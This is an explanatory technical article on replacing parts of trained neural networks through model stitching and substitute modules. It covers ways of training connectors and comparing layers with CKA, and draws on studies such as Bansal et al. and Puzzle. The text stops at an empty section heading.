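# Replacing parts of a trained neural network: model stitching and substitute modules trained to match internal activations

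## Activations, substitute parts and the ways to train them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large store of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program does some task well. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer takes as input the numbers produced by the layer before it. Because the layers form a chain, an experimenter can remove part of a trained network and put another part in its place. The new part may come from a second trained network or be a new module trained for that position. The replacement has succeeded if the modified network still recognises images or continues text about as well as before, but what that success means is much less obvious.

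People replace parts for different reasons. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined halves of image classifiers to test whether separately trained networks learn the same things. At Nvidia, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024), in *Puzzle*, cut the cost of running a language model with 70 billion weights by swapping in parts that need less computation. The resulting model had 51 billion weights, ran 2.17 times as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a network, use substitutes that a person can understand.

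### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Write $f$ for a network and $f_1, \dots, f_m$ for its layers. Then

$$f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1,$$

where the circle means that the output of the layer on its right becomes the input of the layer on its left. A cut after layer $i$ leaves an early half $f_{\le i}$ and a late half $f_{>i}$. The early half turns an input $x$ into activations, the numbers that layer $i$ outputs for that input, and the late half turns activations into an answer. Over many inputs the activations form a matrix, which Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, lay out with one row per input and one column per neuron. Weights are frozen when training leaves them unchanged.

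In many networks a layer adds to its input instead of overwriting it. A residual block takes in $x$, computes some function $F(x)$ and passes on $x + F(x)$. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is a stack of such blocks. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a vector that every block updates in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. With $h^{(\ell)}$ for the vector after block $\ell$, and some rescaling left out,

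$$a = h^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}(h^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = a + \mathrm{FF}(a).$$

This running vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as the shared channel that all parts of a transformer read from and write to.

Because a layer's output is added to the stream, a substitute for an attention layer has to supply only what the old layer added. An experimenter can even delete the layer and leave the rest of the stream in place, as Bercovich and colleagues allowed their search to do. The addition also affects where to cut the network. Everything passes through the stream between two blocks, but inside a block the shortcut carries $x$ around the cut. Bansal and colleagues therefore put their seams between residual blocks, although they note that a seam inside one is possible.

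### Joining halves and training substitutes

Model stitching connects the early layers of one trained network, the sender $f$, to the later layers of another, the receiver $g$. A small trained map $T$, the stitching layer, goes in between:

$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}.$$

Both networks stay frozen and only $T$ is trained. $T$ is usually affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) follows the common practice of applying the same affine map at every position of an image, or at every token in a transformer. Such a layer can recombine the features at each position or token but cannot carry information between them.

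The usual score is the stitching penalty, the loss (or error) of the stitched model minus that of the intact receiver:

$$\mathcal{L}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}) - \mathcal{L}(g).$$

A penalty near zero means the sender's early layers work about as well as the receiver's own, and a negative penalty means they work better.

$T$ is kept simple because a powerful connector could learn the task by itself, and then the score would provide little evidence about the sender. Bansal and colleagues also tried the extreme case of retraining all the layers above the cut. That left so much freedom that the result could fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

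The other operation needs no second network. The experimenter removes one block and trains a substitute module to imitate it, using examples produced by the original block. The substitute can be a quite different kind of module. In *Puzzle*, the options for an attention layer included forms of attention that need less computation, a single linear layer, and no layer at all. With 54 combinations of attention and feed-forward options in each of 80 layers, there were too many complete candidates to train them all, so Bercovich and colleagues trained the new parts separately and assembled them afterwards.

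### Why activations do not fit as they are

It would be simpler to skip the stitching layer and feed the sender's activations straight into the receiver. This fails even for networks that compute exactly the same function, and a very small example is enough to show why. Take two linear layers with nothing between them, so that the output is $W_2 W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 M^{-1})(M W_1).$$

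Let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first network has hidden activations $(3, 7)$ and output $3 - 7 = -4$. Multiplying by $M$ swaps the two hidden neurons, so the second network has hidden activations $(7, 3)$. Its last layer is $W_2 M^{-1} = (-1 \;\; 1)$, so its output is also $-7 + 3 = -4$. The two networks agree on every input. But feeding the first network's activations into the second network's last layer gives $-3 + 7 = +4$. If the sign of the output is the decision, this hybrid gives the opposite decision to both original networks whenever their output is nonzero. Adding a stitching layer equal to $M$ between the two parts restores the original output for every input.

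Real networks fail in the same way. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, joined halves of image classifiers that had the same design but different random starting weights. As a baseline, they joined the halves without a connector and measured cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident errors, against the receiver's own predictions. On a ten-class task, the average loss over all layers was 6.99 for one design and 4.69 for another. Giving each class a probability of one tenth would produce a loss of about 2.30, so the halves joined without a connector did far worse than uniform guessing.

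The example used linear layers, but most networks put a nonlinear function between them, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This restricts which changes of coordinates the next layer can undo. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition. A change $A$ is allowed for a nonlinearity $\sigma$ if some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies $\sigma(Az) = B\sigma(z)$ for all $z$. The next layer can then absorb $B^{-1}$, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Swapping two neurons meets this condition. So does doubling one of them, since ReLU of $2z$ is twice ReLU of $z$ and the next layer can halve the weights it applies to that neuron. Adding two neurons together does not meet it, because for the values 1 and −1, ReLU of the sum is 0 while the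 sum of the ReLUs is 1.

How much freedom remains depends on what is at the cut. The table combines results from Godfrey and colleagues and from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025).

| At the cut | Changes of coordinates that later weights can undo |
|---|---|
| No nonlinearity | Any invertible matrix |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm (rescales a vector by its overall size) | Rotations and reflections |
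| ReLU | Reordering neurons, scaling each by a positive number |
| Sigmoid, or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | Reordering neurons |

Any rotation of the residual stream has to be the same throughout, because the blocks add their outputs to a common vector. In practice the stream's individual coordinates carry some special meaning, although this freedom to rotate the stream implies that they should not. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to Adam, the optimiser used in training, because it rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

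Godfrey and colleagues checked the theory on a small image classifier. They transformed the activations at one layer, froze everything up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The network recovered much more of its accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. When separately trained networks were stitched together, a connector restricted to reordering and rescaling left accuracy clearly below the original, while an unrestricted affine map nearly restored it. Separately trained networks therefore differ by more than these exact symmetries.

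### Where to apply the training signal

A connector or a substitute needs something to aim at, and there are three places to put the target.

At the seam, the aim is to reproduce the receiver's own activations. This is direct matching:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x \left\| T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \right\|^2.$$

Training a stitching layer $T$ to match activations requires inputs but no labels. If $T$ is affine, this is an ordinary least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. Substitute modules can be trained in the same way. Bercovich and colleagues feed the old block and the new one the same input and minimise the mean squared error between their outputs, divided by the error of an all-zero output, so a perfect copy scores 0 and a module that outputs only zeros scores 1.

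At the network's output, the aim is to reproduce what the intact receiver finally produces, whatever happens at the seam:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_x \, D\big(g(x),\; g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x)))\big).$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. For language models it is often the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of predicted probabilities.

The third target is the correct answer $y$ from a labelled dataset:

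$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\; y\big).$$

This is task-loss matching. Csiszárik and colleagues also use the term for training to imitate the receiver's predictions, since neither target restricts the activations where the parts join. In their experiments, the two losses gave highly correlated results.

Direct matching treats errors of the same size equally, whether they lie in directions that later layers depend on or ignore. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the error at the seam to the order of a thousandth but still found much larger differences in the final features, especially when the seam came early. They attribute this to the frozen layers, which accumulate and may amplify small mismatches. Using many substitute modules creates a related problem, because each one trains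 on clean inputs from the original network but receives the slightly wrong outputs of earlier substitutes in the assembled model.

Task-loss matching avoids this because its loss measures the errors that reach the output. But $T$ may produce activations unlike any the receiver got in its own network, and the output may still be correct. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that a good score from task-loss matching is weak evidence of similarity, though a bad score is still useful evidence against it. A bad score can also mislead, because gradient training can fail to find a good connector. Csiszárik and colleagues got their most stable results when they initialized $T$ with the least-squares solution.

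*Puzzle* compares the training signals on one model. After assembling the 51-billion-weight network from its separately trained blocks, Bercovich and colleagues trained the whole network in separate runs of about 5 billion tokens, each with a different loss. Before this training, it averaged 82.55 on two benchmarks, against 85.48 for the original. Matching the original's predictions raised the average to 83.07, matching its hidden vectors raised it to 83.40, and doing both raised it to 84.16. Training only on the true next token, the language-model version of a labelled task, lowered it to 77.83. Gaps of under a point on two benchmarks deserve little weight, but a drop of nearly five points is hard to dismiss. Almost all of that drop came from the conversation benchmark, while the score on exam questions hardly changed. Bercovich and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the new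 training text, since they had the original's weights but not its training data.

### What a working replacement could show

Csiszárik and colleagues separate two meanings of "similar". Representational similarity concerns the activations themselves: it compares two activation matrices by their geometry, with a score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Functional similarity concerns use, namely whether the receiver can do its task with the sender's activations. (Klabunde and colleagues apply the second term more broadly, to any likeness between the outputs of two whole networks.)

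Geometric and functional similarity can differ. Bansal and colleagues imagine adding a thousand columns of random noise to an activation matrix. This changes the geometry and lowers CKA, but a stitching layer can discard the noise and work as well as before. CKA is also symmetric, while functional similarity is not, because $f$ may work well in place of $g$ even when $g$ does not work in place of $f$.

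We can ask three questions about any replacement that works. One is whether the two parts carry the same features, meaning the properties of an input that the activations encode, such as a curve at some spot in an image. Close agreement between the activations after a simple change of coordinates is better evidence of this than a low penalty, which is not enough on its own.

Another question is whether the part is modular, meaning that someone can replace it using only its inputs and outputs, without retraining the rest. This is a weaker requirement, because a substitute may do the same job by other means. The result of 82.55 in *Puzzle* suggests considerable modularity, since the blocks had not yet been trained together. The remaining gap to 85.48 roughly measures what was missing.

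The last question is whether features transfer, so that what one network learned is useful inside another that differs in size, training data or task. The main concern is that a connector trained on the new task may learn part of that task itself. A fair test therefore has to compare the result with what the same connector achieves on an untrained sender.

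## Joining two independently trained image classifiers

Two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, are usually about equally accurate, although their weights look very different. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) devised the stitching layer to test whether such differences are real or only apparent.

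### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi called two sets of activations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ equivalent if some map $E$ turns one into the other for every image $x$:

$$\phi'(x) \approx E\,\phi(x).$$

The existence of a map proves little by itself. If $\phi$ gives different activations for every image, one could in principle recover $x$ from $\phi(x)$ and then compute $\phi'(x)$, whatever the two networks had learned. A simple map is more interesting, and Lenc and Vedaldi used a layer of linear filters. They nicknamed the joined convolutional neural networks (CNNs) "Franken-CNNs". A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over an image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The grid of responses from one filter is called a channel.

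Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, as the receiver. The three senders had similar designs but were trained on different data: ImageNet (the labelled photographs AlexNet was also trained on), Places (a collection of scenes), or a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi trained every stitching layer on ImageNet labels and counted how often the joined network's top guess was wrong. The intact AlexNet was wrong on 43% of the validation images.

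| Cut after convolutional layer | Sender trained on ImageNet | Sender trained on both | Sender trained on Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

When they left the activations unchanged at the seam, the error was above 99%, about what guessing among a thousand classes would give.

Swapping the first two layers lowered accuracy by at most four points, whatever data the sender was trained on. Deeper in the network, the training data mattered more. At the fifth layer, accuracy fell by 22 points with the Places network, 9 with the network trained on both collections, and 7 with the ImageNet network. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes, while the fifth is more specific to the task. The results fit that conclusion, but Lenc and Vedaldi compared them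 only with chance, which is a low bar for a stitching layer that was itself trained on ImageNet labels.

They trained on labels because of a related experiment, in which they flipped images upside down and fitted a linear map to undo the effect of the flip on AlexNet's activations. From the third convolutional layer on, a map fitted to the activations reproduced them more closely than a map trained on the labels, but the network classified images less accurately with it.

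### Snowflakes and happy families

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test a broader claim about what training does, and described two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces internals that are incompatible with those of any other run, even one that differs only in its random start. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, where all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal features, and better networks learn better versions of them. For example, every vision network would have curve detectors, and a network with more training data would have more accurate ones.

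Stitching can test two predictions of the Anna Karenina scenario. The early layers of one successful network should work inside another, even if the two were trained in very different ways ("all roads lead to Rome"). Early layers from a better network should also improve a weaker one ("more is better").

To put a number on this, Bansal and colleagues used the stitching penalty, taking the best connector in a whole permitted family $\mathcal{T}$:

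$$\text{penalty}(r) = \inf_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \mathcal{L}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ r) \; - \; \mathcal{L}(g).$$

Here $g$ is the receiver, $r$ is the early half of the sender (or any other function from images to activations), and the infimum is the lowest loss that any permitted connector can approach. In practice, this value can't be found for a deep network, so they trained $T$ by gradient descent on the training images and estimated the penalty on the test images.

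If $\mathcal{T}$ includes the identity map, the receiver's own early layers have a penalty of at most zero, because the connector can pass their activations through unchanged. A slightly negative penalty is therefore weak evidence that a sender is better. Comparing several senders joined to the same receiver is safer.

Bansal and colleagues usually used the test error rate as $\mathcal{L}$. A penalty of 3% then means three more mistakes per hundred images, which is easier to interpret than the difference between similarity scores of 0.8 and 0.9.

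### The connector and the networks

For convolutional networks the connector was the usual affine map applied at every position, known as a $1 \times 1$ convolution. From the vector $z_{uv}$ of all channel values at position $(u,v)$, it computes

$$z'_{uv} = M z_{uv} + b.$$

Between two layers with 64 channels each, $M$ has 4,096 weights and $b$ has 64 constants. Because the connector treats each position separately, it could not undo a shuffling of the positions. Bansal and colleagues also put batch normalisation, which standardises and rescales each channel, before and after the convolution, which makes training easier without letting the connector represent anything new.

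Using larger filters, up to $9 \times 9$ positions, to join two networks trained from different random starts hardly changed the test error. Letting the connector use neighbouring positions evidently helped little when the sender was well trained, but the experiment doesn't show how much it would help a poor sender.

Most of the small experiments used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The larger ones used ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

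### Different random starts

The mildest test of the snowflakes scenario is to train the same architecture twice. Bansal and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, versions of it with half and double the channels, a 164-layer network and a plain five-layer convolutional network. They also trained pairs of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They joined the two networks in each pair at many depths, and the joined network was at most about 3 percentage points less accurate than the receiver. Networks trained on entirely separate sets of images gave similar results.

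The ResNet-20 networks that Csiszárik and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified about 8% of the test images. Three more percentage points of error would be a noticeable loss, but the error rate would still be far below the 90% expected from random guessing.

Bansal and colleagues called this property stitching connectivity. For two networks $f$ and $g$ with $m$ layers each, let

$$S_i = g_{>i} \circ T_i \circ f_{\le i},$$

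where $T_i$ is the trained connector for a cut after layer $i$. At $i = 0$ this is simply $g$, and at $i = m$ it is $f$. The sequence $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_m$ therefore turns one network into the other, one layer at a time. The two networks are stitching-connected if every model along the way has a test loss comparable to that of the originals.

In a plain convolutional network, the connector can be multiplied into the weights of the neighbouring layer, so every $S_i$ has the same architecture as the two originals. (In a residual network, the merger is not exact because the shortcut around the next block would need the same map.) This shared architecture makes the property resemble mode connectivity, an earlier finding that a low-loss path through weight space often links two trained networks. Stitching gives discrete steps instead of a continuous path, but the network at each step is easy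 to interpret because all but one of its layers come unchanged from $f$ or $g$.

Bansal and colleagues conjectured that, for natural architectures and data, almost any two networks produced by the same training procedure are stitching-connected. This is not mathematically inevitable, because a large network has an enormous number of weight settings that fit the training data perfectly, including some that merely memorise it. Two arbitrary settings of this kind could work in entirely different ways. If the conjecture holds, stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, strongly favours solutions with compatible internal representations.

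### Different training signals

A harder test is to train the sender on a different task. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without labels. SimCLR, for example, trains a network to give similar activations to two altered copies of the same picture. Bansal and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks, each trained with one of three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV or DINO). Only the linear classifier at the end of each network was trained on labels. They joined these senders to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels.

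The joined networks' error was at most about 5 percentage points above the receiver's. On their own, most of the networks classified about 75% of ImageNet images correctly, and SimCLR classified 68.8% correctly. In a smaller experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the SimCLR network worked both as sender and as receiver. Joining the networks raised the error by at most 3%, the same range as for two ordinary networks with different random initializations, even though CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. Bansal and colleagues inferred that the activations differed mainly in directions that the classifier does not use.

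They also degraded the labels. Some senders learned only to tell animals from objects, and others learned from CIFAR-10 labels of which 10%, 50% or 100% were random. When joined to a normally trained network, the first half of the senders' layers worked as well as the receiver's own, except in the sender trained on entirely random labels. Penalties appeared in the later layers, which agrees with Lenc and Vedaldi's finding that deep layers are more specific to the task.

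### Better parts in a weaker network

To test the "more is better" prediction, Bansal and colleagues kept the receiver fixed and changed the sender. The receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 images, and the senders were trained on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. Layers from the sender trained on 25,000 images lowered the receiver's error without retraining it. The result could easily have been different, because a network trained on more data might have learned different kinds of features, such as the fur on an ear instead of the presence of sky, which the receiver's later layers might not have been able to use.

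The gain depended on where the networks were joined. All three senders performed about equally well when joined after the first few layers, but those trained on less data performed much worse when joined in the middle. This suggested that some layers need far fewer training examples than others. To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 images, froze the layers at both ends (about half of the total), and trained the rest on the full dataset. Its accuracy came within 2 points of a normally trained network's according to their main text, or about 3 according to their appendix.

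Training time and width gave similar results. Layers from a network trained for 160 epochs were useful in a receiver trained for 80, so the extra training had not made the activations incompatible. Layers from a network with twice as many channels improved a narrower network, but layers from the narrower network did not improve the wider one. Brown (2024), in *Understanding the Inner-Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, later reported the same benefits of data and width when stitching language models.

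These results are the 2021 paper's best evidence that parts of a network are modular. A penalty near zero means only that the new part did no harm, but here a better part improved the performance of later layers that had never been trained with it. Comparing senders also rules out the extra trained connector as the cause of the improvement, because every sender had the same kind of connector.

### An untrained sender as a control

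Bansal and colleagues used an untrained sender with random weights to check how much of the task the connector learns by itself.

The untrained sender, used as a control, had a high penalty when the cut came late in the network. The connector could not make up for many layers of random processing, so the low penalties of self-supervised senders at the same depth must come from something those senders had learned. But at the earliest cuts, the untrained sender also had a low penalty. CKA followed the same trend, and Bansal and colleagues took the agreement to mean that the early layers of a trained network resemble random ones.

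A small calculation suggests one reason. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. A layer of 64 random filters of this size is more than enough to span all 27 dimensions, so some linear combination of their responses equals the response of any learned filter. A $1 \times 1$ convolution can compute that combination. The equality is no longer exact once the nonlinearity and later layers are involved, but at the first layer a linear connector can still recover nearly everything the receiver needs from untrained filters.

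This weakens some of the earlier conclusions. Lenc and Vedaldi found that AlexNet's first two layers could be swapped freely, but untrained layers might have done nearly as well, so the finding alone does not show that training had given the senders the same early features. Part of the result with degraded labels has the same weakness. The evidence from the middle and late layers is stronger, although the control only rules out a connector that can extract the answer from random activations. A trained sender with useful but different features would also pass it.

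### Why the connector should be weak

Bansal and colleagues described stitching as a "happy middle" between simpler ways of testing a set of activations. Using no connector is too strict, because even reordering the neurons breaks the joined network. Full fine-tuning, which retrains everything above the cut, is too lenient. They showed this by freezing the early layers of an untrained 164-layer network and training the later layers from fresh starting weights, after which the network could still reach high accuracy.

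Another common test is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on a layer's activations. A probe measures how close the activations are to a final answer, so the early layers of an excellent network usually score below the late layers of a mediocre one. Stitching avoids this problem because the receiver's later layers do the remaining nonlinear processing. It also tests whether the activations are compatible with another network, which a probe cannot do.

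### Fitting the connector in two ways

Csiszárik and colleagues were stitching networks at the same time as Bansal and colleagues, who learned of this only after completing their own work. Csiszárik and colleagues focused on how to fit the connector, comparing direct matching by least squares with task-loss matching. They scored each joined network by its relative accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by the receiver's.

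The CIFAR-10 experiments used ResNet-20 and Tiny-10, a simple ten-layer convolutional network, and always joined networks of the same design at the same depth. Task-loss matching came close to full accuracy at most layers of ResNet-20, and accuracy did not collapse at any layer of Tiny-10. Direct matching was clearly worse and collapsed at several layers, though it did fairly well through much of ResNet-20 and at almost every layer of Tiny-10.

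Task-loss matching did worst at the cut after the first convolution of ResNet-20, where relative accuracy was about 80%. This is surprising because early layers were easy to stitch in the other experiments. ResNet-20 has only 16 filters at that point, too few to span the 27 dimensions of a 3×3 colour patch, so one network's filters may miss something the other's respond to. This explanation is a guess, but it is consistent with the paper's finding that stitching worked better in wider networks.

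They also joined larger Inception V1 networks. The receiver had learned to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the sender had learned either the same task or ImageNet classification. The table gives the range of relative accuracy across nine layers.

| Sender | Least squares | Task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CelebA | 98.7–100.0% | 99.8–100.1% |
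| Trained on ImageNet | 93.5–97.7% | 97.0–99.8% |

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because always giving the more common answer for each attribute already achieves a relative accuracy of 87.6%, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out. The lowest task-loss result with an ImageNet sender achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement over that baseline, and the lowest least-squares result achieves a little under half. The pairs of CelebA networks still do very well by this measure.

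Least squares was most useful as a starting point for training. Earlier researchers had found that training linear maps between networks often got stuck in poor solutions, so they kept to the shallowest layers. Csiszárik and colleagues trained connectors for pairs of Tiny-10 networks from 50 random starts and 50 least-squares starts. Most reached a similar accuracy, and the least-squares starts were consistently good, but some of the random starts gave poor results. Any measured performance is therefore only a lower bound on the best connector's performance.

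Starting from the least-squares map also shows that the connector that performs best on the task is not the one that best reproduces the receiver's activations. On the images used for fitting, no other linear map brings the sender's activations closer to the receiver's. Training on the task can therefore only worsen this match, and the match did get worse as the loss fell. A separate experiment lowered a layer's CKA with itself below 0.7 with almost no change in accuracy.

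Both direct matching and task-loss matching work better when each neuron of the receiver can draw on many neurons of the sender, rather than being paired with just one. When Csiszárik and colleagues forced most entries of the matrix to zero, the accuracy of direct matching dropped sharply at around 80 to 90% zeros, while task-loss matching tolerated more zeros. If the two networks share features, they spread them over their neurons in different ways.

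### The inference to shared features

Csiszárik and colleagues concluded only that networks of the same design can be functionally similar even when standard measures of representational similarity give them varying scores. Bansal and colleagues went further, taking stitching connectivity to mean that separately trained networks have essentially equivalent internal representations, and presented their results as evidence for the Anna Karenina scenario. Others later disputed this inference. *Model Stitching* (2023) and Balogh and Jelasity questioned whether trained connectors reproduce the activations that the receiver normally takes as input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched networks that represent very different information.

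## Scoring how alike two layers are: centered kernel alignment

When a stitched network works, it is hard to tell how much the trained connector contributed. A more direct test is to run two networks on the same inputs and compare their activations without a connector. Individual neurons do not correspond from one network to another, so *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) checks whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. Its score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), is now one of the most common ways to compare layers.

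### Building the score

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two layers' activation matrices for the same $n$ inputs. Their rows (inputs) must match, but they can have different numbers of columns (neurons). We subtract each column's mean from that column so that a constant offset in a neuron doesn't affect the score. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ stand for the centred matrices.

The next step is to compute a Gram matrix for each layer:

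$$K = XX^\top, \qquad L = YY^\top.$$

The entry $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large and positive when the layer treats the two inputs alike. Both Gram matrices are $n \times n$ however wide the layers are, so they can be compared entry by entry. Multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products gives

$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij} = \mathrm{tr}(KL) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2,$$

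where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries in a matrix. The right-hand side involves pairs of neurons instead of pairs of inputs, but the total is the same. Divided by $(n-1)^2$, it is the linear form of the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a statistic first proposed for testing whether two sets of variables are independent.

HSIC grows when either layer's activations get larger, so the last step is to normalise it:

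$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Take three inputs and two layers of one neuron each, with centred activations $x = (1, 0, -1)$ and $y = (1, 1, -2)$. The Gram matrices are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \\ 1 & 1 & -2 \\ -2 & -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

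The products of matching entries add up to $1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9$. The squares of the entries add up to 4 for $K$ and 36 for $L$, with square roots 2 and 6. CKA is therefore $9/(2 \times 6) = 0.75$. Both layers separate the first input from the third, but the first layer puts the second input halfway between them, while the second layer groups it with the first. (For one-neuron layers, CKA is simply the squared correlation.)

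### Changes that leave the score alone

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations leaves every dot product unchanged, so it also leaves CKA unchanged. Reordering the neurons is a special case. Multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change CKA either, because the normalisation cancels it. But scaling one neuron's activations more than another's does change CKA.

Older scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignore stretching too. CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Applying any invertible matrix to a layer's activations leaves the score unchanged. This seems reasonable, since the next layer's weights could compensate for the matrix.

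Kornblith and colleagues proved that this freedom makes a score useless for wide layers. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, an invertible matrix can generally turn its activations into those of any other layer of the same width, so a score that ignores such matrices cannot distinguish the layers. In the example above, the centred activations for the three inputs can vary in only two dimensions, so any two layers with two independent neurons each have a perfect CCA score, whatever they compute.

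They also argued that the relative size of directions carries information. Separately trained networks develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and gradient descent learns fastest along such directions. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat this. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal patterns of the two layers across the inputs, and $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ the variances along them. Then

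$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda_i \mu_j \langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j \mu_j^2}},$$

where $p_1$ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. CCA gives a faint direction, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as a dominant one. CKA weights each pair by its variances. Two variants of CCA try to fix this: SVCCA drops the faintest directions first, and projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to those that account for more of a layer's activity.

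The Procrustes distance is another alternative. It measures how far apart the activations remain after the best possible rotation or reflection $Q$:

$$\min_{Q} \|XQ - Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. CKA uses the sum of their squares, so the strongest shared directions dominate it more. If we scale $x$ and $y$ from the example to unit length, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 2.

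Computing this distance also produces the map $Q$, which can serve as a stitching layer. When Csiszárik and colleagues tried this on their image classifiers, the best rotation gave the same accuracy in later layers as the best unrestricted linear map.

### Finding the same layer in another training run

When two networks with the same architecture are trained from different random starts, a good similarity score should rate each layer in the first as most similar to the layer at the same depth in the second. Kornblith and colleagues tested this on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, counting how often each score picked out the right layer.

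| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with a similarity that falls off with distance (three settings) | 80.6–99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| SVCCA (two versions) | 9.9%, 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA (two versions) | 1.4%, 10.6% |

Random guessing would be right about a tenth of the time, so the CCA methods scored either slightly above chance or below it. Linear HSIC is CKA without the normalisation, and adding that step raised accuracy from 22.2% to 99.3%.

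CKA's lead was much smaller on transformers, where all layers have the same width. Every score did well above chance there, and one version of CCA was slightly better than most. The test also assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job. That is plausible for two runs of one architecture, but the test doesn't help interpret a score of 0.6 between different architectures.

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to compare networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. The early layers of the two groups were similar to each other and much less similar to those of untrained networks. By contrast, the stitching tests and CKA scores of Bansal and colleagues did not separate trained early layers from untrained ones.

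They also found that the directions two networks share are mostly those with the largest variance, and that these are far fewer than the layer's dimensions. In the layer just before the classifier, there were about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Two layers can therefore score highly because they share a few high-variance directions, even if most of their lower-variance directions differ.

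### Why unrelated layers can score near 1

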